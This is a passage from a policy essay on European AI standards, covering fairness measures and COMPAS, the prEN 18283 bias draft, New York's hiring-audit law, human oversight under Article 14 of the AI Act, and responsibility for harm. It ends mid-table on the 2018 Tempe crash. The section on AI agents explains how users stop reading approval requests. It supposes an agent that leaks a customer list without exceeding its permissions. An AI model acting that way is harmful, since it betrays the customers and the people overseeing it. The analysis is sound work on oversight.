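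The provider could try to make the false positive rates equal. If it raised group B's rate to 0.20 and left the false negative rate alone, the program would recommend 160 unqualified people from group B along with the 160 qualified ones. Half of its recommendations for that group would then be wrong, and PPV would no longer be equal across the groups. If the provider instead lowered group A's rate to 0.05 and kept PPV at 0.8, the program would have to reject 400 of the 500 qualified people in group A, which would make the false negative rates unequal.

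Better predictions reduce the conflict. With a PPV of 0.95 and an FNR of 0.05, the false positive rates would be 0.05 for group A and 0.0125 for group B, a much smaller gap. But even a program that never made a mistake would recommend 50% of group A and 20% of group B, which violates demographic parity.

Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict whether defendants will commit further crimes. Here a "positive" is a high-risk label, which harms the defendant, whereas in hiring it is a recommendation. The news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova found that both claims were correct in data on 6,150 defendants. The recorded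 reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants, so a program that satisfied predictive parity could not also have equal error rates.

The result doesn't determine which side had the better idea of fairness, and a standards committee can't resolve that disagreement with more statistical expertise. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of it.

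### Who counts as qualified?

The base rates may themselves be biased. The COMPAS figures count people as reoffenders if police arrested them again, so if police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's base rate will look too high. A similar problem arises when employers define "qualified" by managers' past ratings. A hiring program could then satisfy equal opportunity perfectly and still reproduce the managers' prejudices, because it would select the same share of each group's "qualified" applicants, but only those the managers would have rated highly would count as qualified.

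Employers rarely learn how the people they rejected would have performed, so testers can't observe the false negative rate directly and have to rely on a substitute, such as the opinion of experienced recruiters. Demographic parity is the easiest of the four to audit because it requires only a count of applicants and recommendations in each group. However, an employer could satisfy it by recommending the best men and picking women at random.

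Committees had documented many such problems before work on the European standard began. ISO/IEC TR 24027, *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), covers prejudices that people bring to a project as well as faults in the data. It defines 23 types of bias and describes ways to assess and treat them, according to Smith's slides, *Operationalising AI bias standards* (2023). But as a technical report, it informs developers without requiring anything of them. A later specification, ISO/IEC TS 12791, describes how to treat unwanted bias and has a clause on acceptance criteria. Davis and Schmidt find that this specification and a European report on data quality both avoid the disputed questions of what bias is and how to mitigate it properly.

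### What the European draft requires

JTC 21's draft standard on bias, prEN 18283, opened for public comment in October 2026. Napolitano reports that it acknowledges the conflict between the measures and gives providers a procedure for handling it. The provider first identifies the groups at risk, starting from the list in Article 21 of the EU Charter, which includes sex, ethnic origin, disability and age. For each risk, it chooses a measure and justifies the choice. Before it runs the tests, it must also set its tolerances, meaning how large an error it will accept. The provider records all of this in a "bias profile", which becomes part of the system's technical documentation.

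The draft also requires evidence that a system is within tolerance before it can pass. Suppose a provider has set a tolerance of 5 percentage points for the gap in false negative rates. Its program rejects 20% of qualified applicants in a large group and 24 out of 100 in a small one. With so few people in the small group, the true gap could be as large as 12 points, or there could be no gap. The difference is not statistically significant, so a tester who presumed the program to be fair would pass it. Under the draft, the tester would have to collect more data to establish whether the gap is below 5 points. This requirement matters most for small minorities, who would otherwise get the least protection because there is so little data about them.

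The draft requires testing of the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing real-world outcomes. For a hiring program, the output might be a score and the outcome an interview. Two groups may have nearly equal average scores, yet an employer who interviews only the ten highest scorers may see almost nobody from one of the groups.

The draft's scope also raises the question of who decides that a bias is undesirable. DIN's *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* (2026) describes the scope as including bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". The scope refers to the context of the AI Act, so companies presumably can't declare a discriminatory result to be wanted, but the quoted phrase doesn't mention the rejected applicant.

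### Who should choose the measure?

The main argument for leaving the choice to providers is that different uses cause different kinds of harm. A hiring program harms qualified applicants when it overlooks them, which is a reason to require equal opportunity. With a fraud detector, the harm falls on honest claimants who are flagged, so there is reason to require equal false positive rates. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment but difficult to justify for predicting crime. A committee that imposed one measure on every product would choose the wrong measure for some of them. Davis and Schmidt warn that the standards bodies could write rules too vague to guide anyone, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems.

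However, a provider can choose the measure that makes its product look fairest. The program in the table above satisfies equal opportunity and predictive parity but fails the other two measures, and its provider could write a sensible justification for choosing either measure it passes. Fixing the tolerances in advance prevents the crudest cheating, but a company that has spent a year building a program usually knows roughly how it will perform. And where providers assess their own products, the justification doesn't have to convince anyone outside the company.

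A better standard would name a default measure for each common use and require providers to report the others as well. For hiring, the default could be equal opportunity, and providers would also report the share of each group that the program recommends, as a warning sign. A provider could depart from the default if it explained why. This would leave some room for unusual products, and an authority comparing ten hiring programs would still have the same figures for all of them. The committee would be making an ethical choice that people could dispute, but under the current draft each company makes that choice in private.

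Napolitano's main complaint is that the bias profile stays between the provider and the authorities. People affected by automated decisions have some rights to an explanation, but no right to know in advance which measure the provider chose, what biases it found or how much error it considers acceptable. Discrimination therefore emerges only when somebody looks for it. For example, the campaign group Global Witness investigated Facebook's job adverts, and a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA reached the EU's Court of Justice because a person who had been refused credit challenged the decision.

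The complaint is fair, though publishing the profiles might do little for individual applicants, who would have to find the right document and understand it. Researchers, trade unions and equality bodies could make better use of them. New York City has already tried requiring publication, with mixed results.

### What happened in New York

Local Law 144, which New York City enacted in 2021 and began enforcing in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. An independent auditor must examine any "automated employment decision tool" every year that an employer uses it. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity.

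Unlike the European draft, the law prescribes the measure. The auditor calculates the rate at which the tool selects people from each group, and then an impact ratio:

Impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. In the earlier example, group B would have a ratio of 0.4, although the program satisfies equal opportunity. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer may keep using a tool with any ratio as long as it publishes the audit.

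For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched 391 employers' websites for these documents, as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Most of the employers may still have been obeying the law. It applies only if an employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones, so one employer may need an audit while another using the same software does not. Employers decide for themselves whether they meet this definition, so a missing report doesn't prove a violation. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

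The sample consisted mainly of employers that hire graduates of Cornell University, so the figures may not hold for warehouses or restaurants. The published results also looked suspiciously good. Only 9 of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule, whereas auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, tools on the market violated the rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

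A later study by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits* (2025), collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8, but an audit reports many ratios, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one. Missing data was a bigger problem, since 83% of the audits lacked information on race or sex for some applicants. If all those applicants had belonged to the group in question, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is an extreme assumption, but even if they resembled the other applicants, 28% could have been.

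The law lets auditors use invented test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and some audits used scores from a random number generator, which reveal nothing about the tool. Auditors can also pool data from several employers, so a company may publish an audit that includes no data from its own applicants. For tools that give scores, the law requires auditors to compare how many people in each group score above the median, even if the employer interviews only the top 5%.

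Pooling can also hide discrimination in particular jobs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to be mechanics, and another 100 of each apply to be preschool teachers. A program selects 60 men and 30 women as mechanics, and 30 men and 60 women as preschool teachers. The impact ratio is 0.5 for each job but 1 when the auditor combines them. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance because its example calculation appears to merge data in this way. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules also do not settle how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it.

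The city did little to correct these problems. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the first two years of enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city hotline never reached the department. The department found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, where the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential ones. The department agreed to most of the recommendations and now has more money, more staff and a more aggressive commissioner, according to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning to clients from the law firm WilmerHale.

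New York's experience suggests that requiring a specific measure of bias helps but is not enough. Gerchick and her colleagues could compare audits from 31 organisations only because the law required the same ratio from all of them. The law failed mainly where it let the companies it was supposed to check decide matters such as whether it applied to them and whose data to use.

The AI Act avoids part of this problem by covering hiring programs according to their purpose, as *Null Compliance* recommends, although providers can still declare that a system is not high-risk. It also places the main duties on the provider, who has the code and the training data. Most New York employers lease their software and have neither. But prEN 18283 lets the provider choose the measure of bias, a choice New York does not give companies.

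New York also gave employers a reason to hide bad results. An employer that published a ratio of 0.6 gave evidence to anyone who wanted to sue it for discrimination, while one that published nothing risked a fine of at most $1,500 per violation per day from an agency that waited for complaints. If Europe made bias profiles public, it would have to make publishing nothing worse for a company than publishing an unfavourable profile, for example by keeping a product off the market until its profile appeared in a central register.

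## What should a standard require of human oversight?

A New York employer can avoid the bias audit by giving a recruiter enough say in hiring, because the law covers a hiring program only if its output dominates the decision. This exemption makes sense if the recruiter notices when the program is unfair and corrects it, but in two large experiments, described below, most reviewers did not. A standard on human oversight (the arrangements by which people monitor an AI system and can disregard, override or stop it) therefore has to require more than a person's presence.

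### Two reasons for oversight

Oversight may prevent harm. A recruiter who sees that the hiring program has misread the dates on a nurse's CV can put her application back among the candidates. If preventing harm were the only reason for oversight, a standard could measure it entirely by results. The overseer wouldn't need to review every decision or have contact with applicants. A company could replace the overseer with an automatic check that caught more mistakes, and should remove overseers who made the results worse.

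A company or public agency may also owe people a human who answers to them, regardless of the effect on the error rate. Suppose the welfare agency's fraud detector flags a claimant because her income is irregular, and the agency stops her benefits. An official can explain the suspension, hear that she picks fruit in summer and finds little work in winter, and restore the payments. In many cases where EU data protection law allows a fully automated decision with serious effects, it gives the person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

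This second reason requires an official whom the claimant can reach, who knows why the agency stopped her payments and has the power to restore them. It may be enough for the official to act on request, but the claimant needs the hearing before she loses her home. The reason does not apply when a robotaxi brakes for a pedestrian, because there is no claimant and no time for a hearing.

The two reasons can conflict. If officials who hear appeals make more mistakes than the program does, preventing harm is a reason to abolish the appeals, while the duty to answer is a reason to keep them and train the officials better. But the duty has limits, because a claimant also wants a correct decision, and an appeal to an official who restored payments at random would be worthless to her.

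*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the roles people play in running AI systems, finds a similar division in EU law. The data protection rule on automated decisions seems to require a person inside the decision process, while the AI Act requires effective oversight by someone who can intervene but need not take part in every decision. The paper argues that good oversight of the second kind may protect people better than a person inside the process. That is plausible for preventing harm, but a supervisor watching a dashboard isn't accountable to the claimant.

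### Article 14 and the forms of oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act mostly serves the first reason. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable overseers to:

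- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, though police, border, migration and asylum work may be exempt.

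Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives powers to the overseer but gives a rejected applicant no way to reach that person. It also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, which is easier than resisting it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of oversight and legal penalties, notes that the article requires that a human be able to override the system, not that one be present, and doubts that regulators can verify this ability.

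Oversight can take place before, during or after a system's action, and each form depends on different conditions.

| Form | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | An official confirms each suspension before the agency stops the money | Time and information for every case |
| Continuous monitoring | A safety driver watches the road from a self-driving test car | Long periods of attention with little to do |
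| Intervention on an alert | A remote operator helps a robotaxi that reports a blocked road | Early alerts, and few false ones |
| Review afterwards | An analyst compares a month's rejections by sex and ethnicity | Harm that somebody can still repair or prevent from recurring |

Engineers often call the first form "human in the loop", and monitoring with the power to intervene "human on the loop".

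A fatal crash in the United States in 2018 shows how monitoring and alerts can fail together. A self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. According to an opinion piece on the AI Act in The Parliament Magazine, that was long enough for the operator to become complacent, and the car alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels less than three metres in that time, so even an attentive driver could not have used the warning.

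Reviewing a system's output afterwards cannot protect the first person harmed, but it can reveal problems that no single case shows. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, therefore recommend several layers of oversight. For example, a radiologist might correct one patient's report, while a developer watches for declining accuracy across thousands of scans and a compliance officer can order retraining. When they applied their method to hiring, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other.

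### What the draft standards cover

JTC 21's draft on oversight, prEN 18229-3, is mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to the scope in BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The committee had planned to cover oversight in the same document as logging and transparency, but oversight now has its own document. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows the subjects the draft covers.

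The main part begins with risk scenarios and then turns to the "reaction timeframe", which is a sensible order because the time available limits which form of oversight can work. An overseer might need two seconds to notice an alert, five to understand it and three to act. If harm follows the alert within eight seconds, that overseer will be too late, however well trained. The next headings cover the choice of measures and cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. Including such cases is valuable because a provider that has to identify them can't simply name a human overseer as the answer to every risk.

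Another heading in the draft is "Overload and conflict". An operator supervising 30 robotaxis could be overloaded if a storm stops ten of them at once. The draft also has a clause on reviewing who does the overseeing.

The draft groups oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has no category for approval before each action, although a later section on remote biometric identification covers technical measures to prevent "unreviewed identification outputs" and the independence of the reviewers. Independence matters because a second reviewer who can see the first one's answer may repeat it.

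One heading for measures that the provider leaves to the deployer is "Limitations on residual risk". A strict clause under it could stop a provider from selling a dangerous product with instructions to watch it carefully.

The document has one clause on awareness of automation bias and another on testing for it. The testing clause could be the most important in the document, but it is less than a page long. It will add little if it only requires the provider to consider testing. If it requires tests with realistic users and sets a result they must reach, it will make Article 14's duty of awareness something an assessor can check.

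The draft then sets functional requirements for four kinds of intervention, under headings that match the powers in Article 14. In the hiring example, a recruiter *disregards* a score by deciding without it, *overrides* it by inviting an applicant whom the program has rejected, and *reverses* the result by withdrawing a rejection already sent. The fourth intervention is the transition to a safe state, which a stop button doesn't always provide. The fraud detector can stop without hurting claimants as long as the agency keeps paying them. But an automatic insulin pump that stops leaves its user without insulin, so it needs a fallback, such as a fixed dose and an alarm.

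SC 42, the international committee on AI, is writing its own document, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC DIS 42105, 2025). It covers human control and monitoring over a system's whole life cycle and applies to every type of organisation. It extends ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier specification on how people can control automated AI systems. National bodies began a twelve-week ballot on the draft in November 2025. Like ISO/IEC 42005 on impact assessment, the draft offers guidance rather than requirements. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published its own *Human oversight guideline* (2025) for use until the harmonised standards are ready.

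### Do overseers notice discrimination?

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had members of the public add up numbers and play a lending game. They used the results to train programs to predict how well a job applicant would do the sums or how much a borrower would repay. Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned more if the person they picked did well.

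About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received advice from a "generic" program that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, those who used the fair program did not, and those who used the generic program discriminated against women and Italians. The explicit warning did not protect the applicants, which casts doubt on any standard that relies on making overseers aware of a problem.

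However, even when a program graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers therefore describe the result as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair program partly to suit their own preferences, although following either program would have earned most of them more money.

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, reports much closer agreement between people and a program. In the experiment, 528 people in the United States screened applicants online for 16 occupations. In each round they had four minutes to pick three of five men for an interview. Two of the men were white and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and all four had equally good CVs. The fifth was unqualified, so a participant who was paying attention had to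 choose two men from one group and one from the other. The table shows estimates, from the researchers' statistical model, of how often participants chose both white applicants for high-status jobs such as construction manager.

| Simulated AI recommendations | How often they favoured white applicants | How often participants chose both white applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
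| Moderate bias towards white applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Only white applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards non-white applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white applicants | 0% | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias towards white applicants on the behaviour of real language models. Participants copied it almost exactly and resisted only a little when the bias was extreme. The recommendations influenced even some participants who rated them as poor.

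The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the participants were not professional recruiters and had to choose between equally good candidates, where a recommendation is a convenient excuse for picking one. But the candidates' equality also explains why oversight is so hard in real life. Every man the program recommended was qualified, so no single recommendation was wrong. The discrimination showed only in the pattern across many recommendations, which a recruiter who handles a few applications at a time may never see. Looking harder at each CV would not help much. An analyst with a month's results could find the pattern easily, so a standard should require review of the combined results as well as of individual decisions.

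Training is a less certain remedy. Some of Wilson's participants took an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening applicants. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped by 13% and suggests using such tests in hiring courses. Wilson's paper found only a trend, with no significant difference in any direct comparison between groups, so a standard shouldn't yet treat the test as a safeguard.

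People followed the advice loosely in the European experiment and closely in the American one, but they did not reliably separate good advice from bad in either. A standard that only made overseers more sceptical would also lead them to reject more fair advice. In follow-up interviews, some of the European professionals said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted better guidance on when to override a program, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

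### When does a second opinion help?

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which an overseer must find the few wrong outputs among many right ones. Success then depends on two rates, which a short formula can combine. Suppose a program makes yes-or-no decisions and gets a share *e* of them wrong. The overseer overrides a share *h* of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, a share *f* of the right ones. Then

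Errors after oversight = *e* × (1 − *h*) + (1 − *e*) × *f*.

The first term counts the program's mistakes that the overseer misses, and the second counts the mistakes that the overseer adds. Oversight reduces errors only if *e* × *h* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*.

Suppose an overseer catches 60% of a program's wrong decisions and overrides 5% of its right ones. If the program is wrong 20% of the time, oversight cuts the error rate to 12%. If the program is wrong only 5% of the time, the same overseer raises the error rate to 6.75%. An overseer who helps with a poor program can therefore do damage after an upgrade, even if they are just as careful as before. This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often wrong, since a safety driver who brakes ten times for nothing and once for a child has done a good job.

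Earlier experiments fit this pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations tended to succeed where people alone were better than the AI.

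Pairing people with an AI can give better or worse results than using the AI alone. In two tasks, sorting pictures of birds and spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. People alone sorted the birds correctly 81% of the time, and with the AI they reached 90%. People alone judged the reviews correctly 55% of the time, and with the AI they reached only 69%. The people who knew birds could tell when to overrule the AI, while those who read the hotel reviews mostly could not.

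These experiments predate today's models, so their averages are weak evidence about current products. The pattern is still concerning, because as AI improves, there are fewer tasks in which an ordinary reviewer knows more than the program.

Oversight has worked outside the laboratory too. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). A fault had caused the hotline's software to show wrong risk scores for some families. The call workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding a recommendation could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information, including the call itself, and experience of similar families. Wilson's participants had only the CVs, which gave them no reason to prefer one qualified man to another.

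Explanations are a weaker substitute for such knowledge. The Parliament Magazine's piece describes an experiment in which people did not learn to ignore poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. In the European experiment, the professionals could see how much each characteristic, including gender, contributed to an applicant's grade, yet they followed the discriminatory program as often as the fair one.

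People can also lose expertise once they rely on a machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), cited by Gaube and colleagues, studied doctors at Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors found precancerous growths 28.4% of the time before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may have contributed to the drop. But if the AI caused it, testing overseers when a product goes on sale would not show how well they will perform two years later.

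### Approving the actions of AI agents

Human approval before each action is especially hard to sustain with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps. An agent may ask the user's permission to edit files, send messages and make purchases. Suppose, with invented figures, that it asks 100 times a day and that 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous. The user then sees a dangerous request about once every ten working days. Reading each request for 30 seconds takes 50 minutes a day, while clicking "approve" after two seconds takes about three minutes. A user who approves everything will be right 99.9% of the time, so users learn from experience to stop reading the requests.

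More frequent requests would make this worse. A better design would ask only about actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a database or paying an invoice, and would let the agent do the rest within fixed limits. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) develops this idea of overseeing agents in advance and matches it to the powers listed in Article 14. It argues that if reacting to an agent's behaviour is not effective enough on its own, Article 14 would oblige providers of high-risk agents to also design for oversight in advance. Gaube and colleagues likewise expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible for multi-agent systems, which may need limits built in before deployment.

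Limits set in advance can fail because nobody can foresee every dangerous action, and because several harmless steps may add up to a harmful one. An agent allowed to read a customer list and send emails could leak the list without exceeding its permissions. Users would therefore still need a way to stop the agent, and somebody would need to review what it did.

A record of approvals is poor evidence of oversight. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can satisfy the duty to record events without showing that effective oversight was possible. If a log shows only that a user clicked "approve" 100 times, an investigator would still need to know what the agent proposed, what information the user saw and how long the user had to respond.

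### Can oversight make a bad system look acceptable?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies how governments use algorithms, made a well-known case against oversight rules in 2022. Kandikatla and Radeljić's *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) quotes his two main claims, that "people are unable to perform the desired oversight functions" and that oversight policies therefore "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" without dealing with what is wrong with them. For example, a minister whose fraud detector makes too many mistakes can reassure the public that an official checks every case. If the official can't find the mistakes, this false reassurance keeps the program in use, and the official may also be blamed for them.

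The experiments support the first claim for discrimination in hiring and lending, but the results from the bird pictures and the child welfare hotline show that it isn't true in general. What people can do depends on the task, the information they have and how good the program is. Green's claim is therefore better as a default assumption that a provider could rebut with evidence than as a general rule about people.

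His second claim holds whenever a law rewards an organisation for having an overseer without checking the overseer's performance, even if overseers sometimes succeed. New York's exemption does this, and so gives employers a reason to describe their recruiters as more independent than they are. The objection applies less to the AI Act, because Article 14 adds oversight to the provider's other duties without excusing the provider from them. But the same problem arises when the provider judges its residual risk. A provider of a hiring program could classify wrongful rejections as rare because "a recruiter reviews all results", with no evidence that recruiters would catch any of them.

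Green proposed a shift from human oversight to institutional oversight. A public agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned oversight works, then submit both to public review. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly calls for the AI Act's conformity assessment to include randomised controlled trials of whether people can use good advice and ignore or correct bad advice. It says that if an application shows biases that oversight can't prevent, nobody should deploy it in that form. Both proposals accept much of the criticism of human oversight but keep it as a safeguard where tests show that it works.

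The main objection to such experiments is their cost. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare them with checklists. An auditor can quickly tick a box to confirm that an overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) also lists checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time. The professionals who followed the discriminatory program could have passed all of these checks. Experiments measure what people actually do, but they need specialists, and their results may not carry over to another workplace and may become outdated after an update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for example by requiring an experiment when a checklist is inconclusive.

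A better standard would base the choice between a checklist and a test on how the provider uses oversight in its safety argument. If the hiring program would be acceptable even with an inattentive recruiter, a checklist may be enough. If the provider relies on the recruiter to make the risk acceptable, it should have to show that recruiters can do this. This would limit expensive tests to cases where a failure of oversight would hurt somebody. It would also give providers a reason to improve the program rather than rely on the recruiter.

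### What a testable requirement would contain

An assessor can test oversight by planting known errors in realistic work and counting how many the overseers catch. If an official must approve every suspension the fraud detector proposes, a standard could require the provider to test the following four properties. The numbers are examples.

| Property | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Officials stop at least 90% of wrongful suspensions, and at most 5% of justified ones | Plant cases with known answers among ordinary ones |
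| Time available | Payments continue until an official has decided | Leave a case unanswered and check that the money still arrives |
| Workload | No official handles more than 20 cases a day | Measure the detection rate at 20 cases a day, including the last cases of the day |
| Authority to stop | An official can refuse a suspension alone, and a named manager can halt the program the same day | Have both use these powers in a drill, and check whether officials' targets penalise refusals |

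The test for detection need not be large. If officials catch all 29 planted errors, an assessor can say with 95% confidence that they catch more than 90% of such errors, because officials who caught only 90% would catch all 29 about 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If they miss one, the test would need 46 planted errors to support the same conclusion. The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since people who expect a mistake in every second case will look harder than they do at work. If one proposed suspension in ten is wrong, 29 errors require 290 cases. At 20 minutes each, that is about 97 hours, or roughly ten hours for each of ten officials. For a program that makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 cases, the same method would take 290,000 cases, so the provider would need to rely on other protective measures.

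The planted cases must also contain the kinds of error that matter. Officials who are good at spotting a wrong address may still miss a pattern of unfair suspensions among seasonal workers, so the agency would need to check its combined results separately. Because skills fade and programs change, the provider should repeat the test after a major update, and the agency should plant a few cases every month. The agency is better placed to do the monthly checks because it controls the staffing and the targets. Article 26 already requires the agency to suspend use of the system if certain risks arise, according to guidance for deployers from the German technology association VDE.

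Authority is the easiest property to fake, because an official may be formally able to refuse a suspension but have a manager who questions her for doing so often. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly. An assessor should therefore compare the time that targets allow for each case with the time officials needed in the test. If officials needed 20 minutes to reach the required detection rate and their targets allow five, the test result doesn't reflect the agency's oversight in practice.

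If the officials fail the test, the provider should not count their approval as a protective measure. It would have to reduce the risk another way, such as limiting the program to requests for documents, or keep the program off the market. The agency would still owe each claimant an official who can hear her case and restore her payments. An assessor can test this separately by checking how long claimants wait for a hearing, whether they receive reasons, and whether the official who hears the case has the power to change the decision.

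## Who answers for harm when a system met the standard?

If the fraud detector wrongly stops a claimant's benefits, an official can restore them, but she may already have lost her flat while she waited. Somebody may have to answer for that loss, even if the provider followed every clause of the standard and the agency followed the provider's instructions.

"Answering" for harm can mean four things, and they often fall on different people:

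- **Being the cause.** The program caused the suspension by treating irregular income as a sign of fraud, but nobody can fine or punish a program.
- **Being to blame.** People are to blame if they knew or should have known about a danger, could have acted differently, and didn't. A manager who gave officials two minutes for each case might be.
- **Being liable to pay.** The law can make someone pay without any blame. Employers usually pay for damage done by careless employees, for example.
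- **Having to give an account.** The agency may owe the claimant an explanation of what went wrong and what it will change, whether or not it owes her money.

### Can a machine leave nobody to blame?

In "The Responsibility Gap" (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that when a machine that learns causes harm, there may be no one we can fairly blame. He started from the common view that people deserve blame only for what they understand and control. An engineer who writes a faulty rule into a program meets that condition. But a learning program derives its own rules from data and may keep changing them in use, so its maker can't predict what it will do. When it hurts someone, neither the maker nor the operator had enough control to deserve the blame. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

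In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described an older difficulty that arises even without learning machines. In "the problem of many hands", so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. With the fraud detector, one company might supply the data and another train the program, while the agency sets the threshold and an official clicks "confirm". Each can truthfully say that the harm would not have happened without the others.

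People may also blame the wrong person. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that the human nearest to an automated system can take the blame for an accident despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology and its maker. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which the autopilot suddenly returned control to the pilots in a confusing situation.

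One reply to Matthias is that people create the gap and can close it. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that whether anyone is responsible for an autonomous system depends on the choices people make while developing it, rather than on its complexity. A company may know that its system will make a certain kind of mistake even if it can't predict each one. The company still decides whether to release the system, what to log and who will supervise it. A provider's contract can also make the customer responsible for every decision while the provider keeps the code and test results to itself. A standard could require the provider to share the information the customer needs to carry that responsibility.

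I find no good answer to this reply where a company knew the danger, but it doesn't cover every case.

A standard allows some risk, so some injuries will happen even when everyone does what they should. There may be nobody to blame for those injuries. The injured person still needs money and an explanation, and the law can provide both without finding anyone at fault.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

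A self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Her death shows how unevenly the four kinds of responsibility can fall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates crashes, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road, and the car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

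| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
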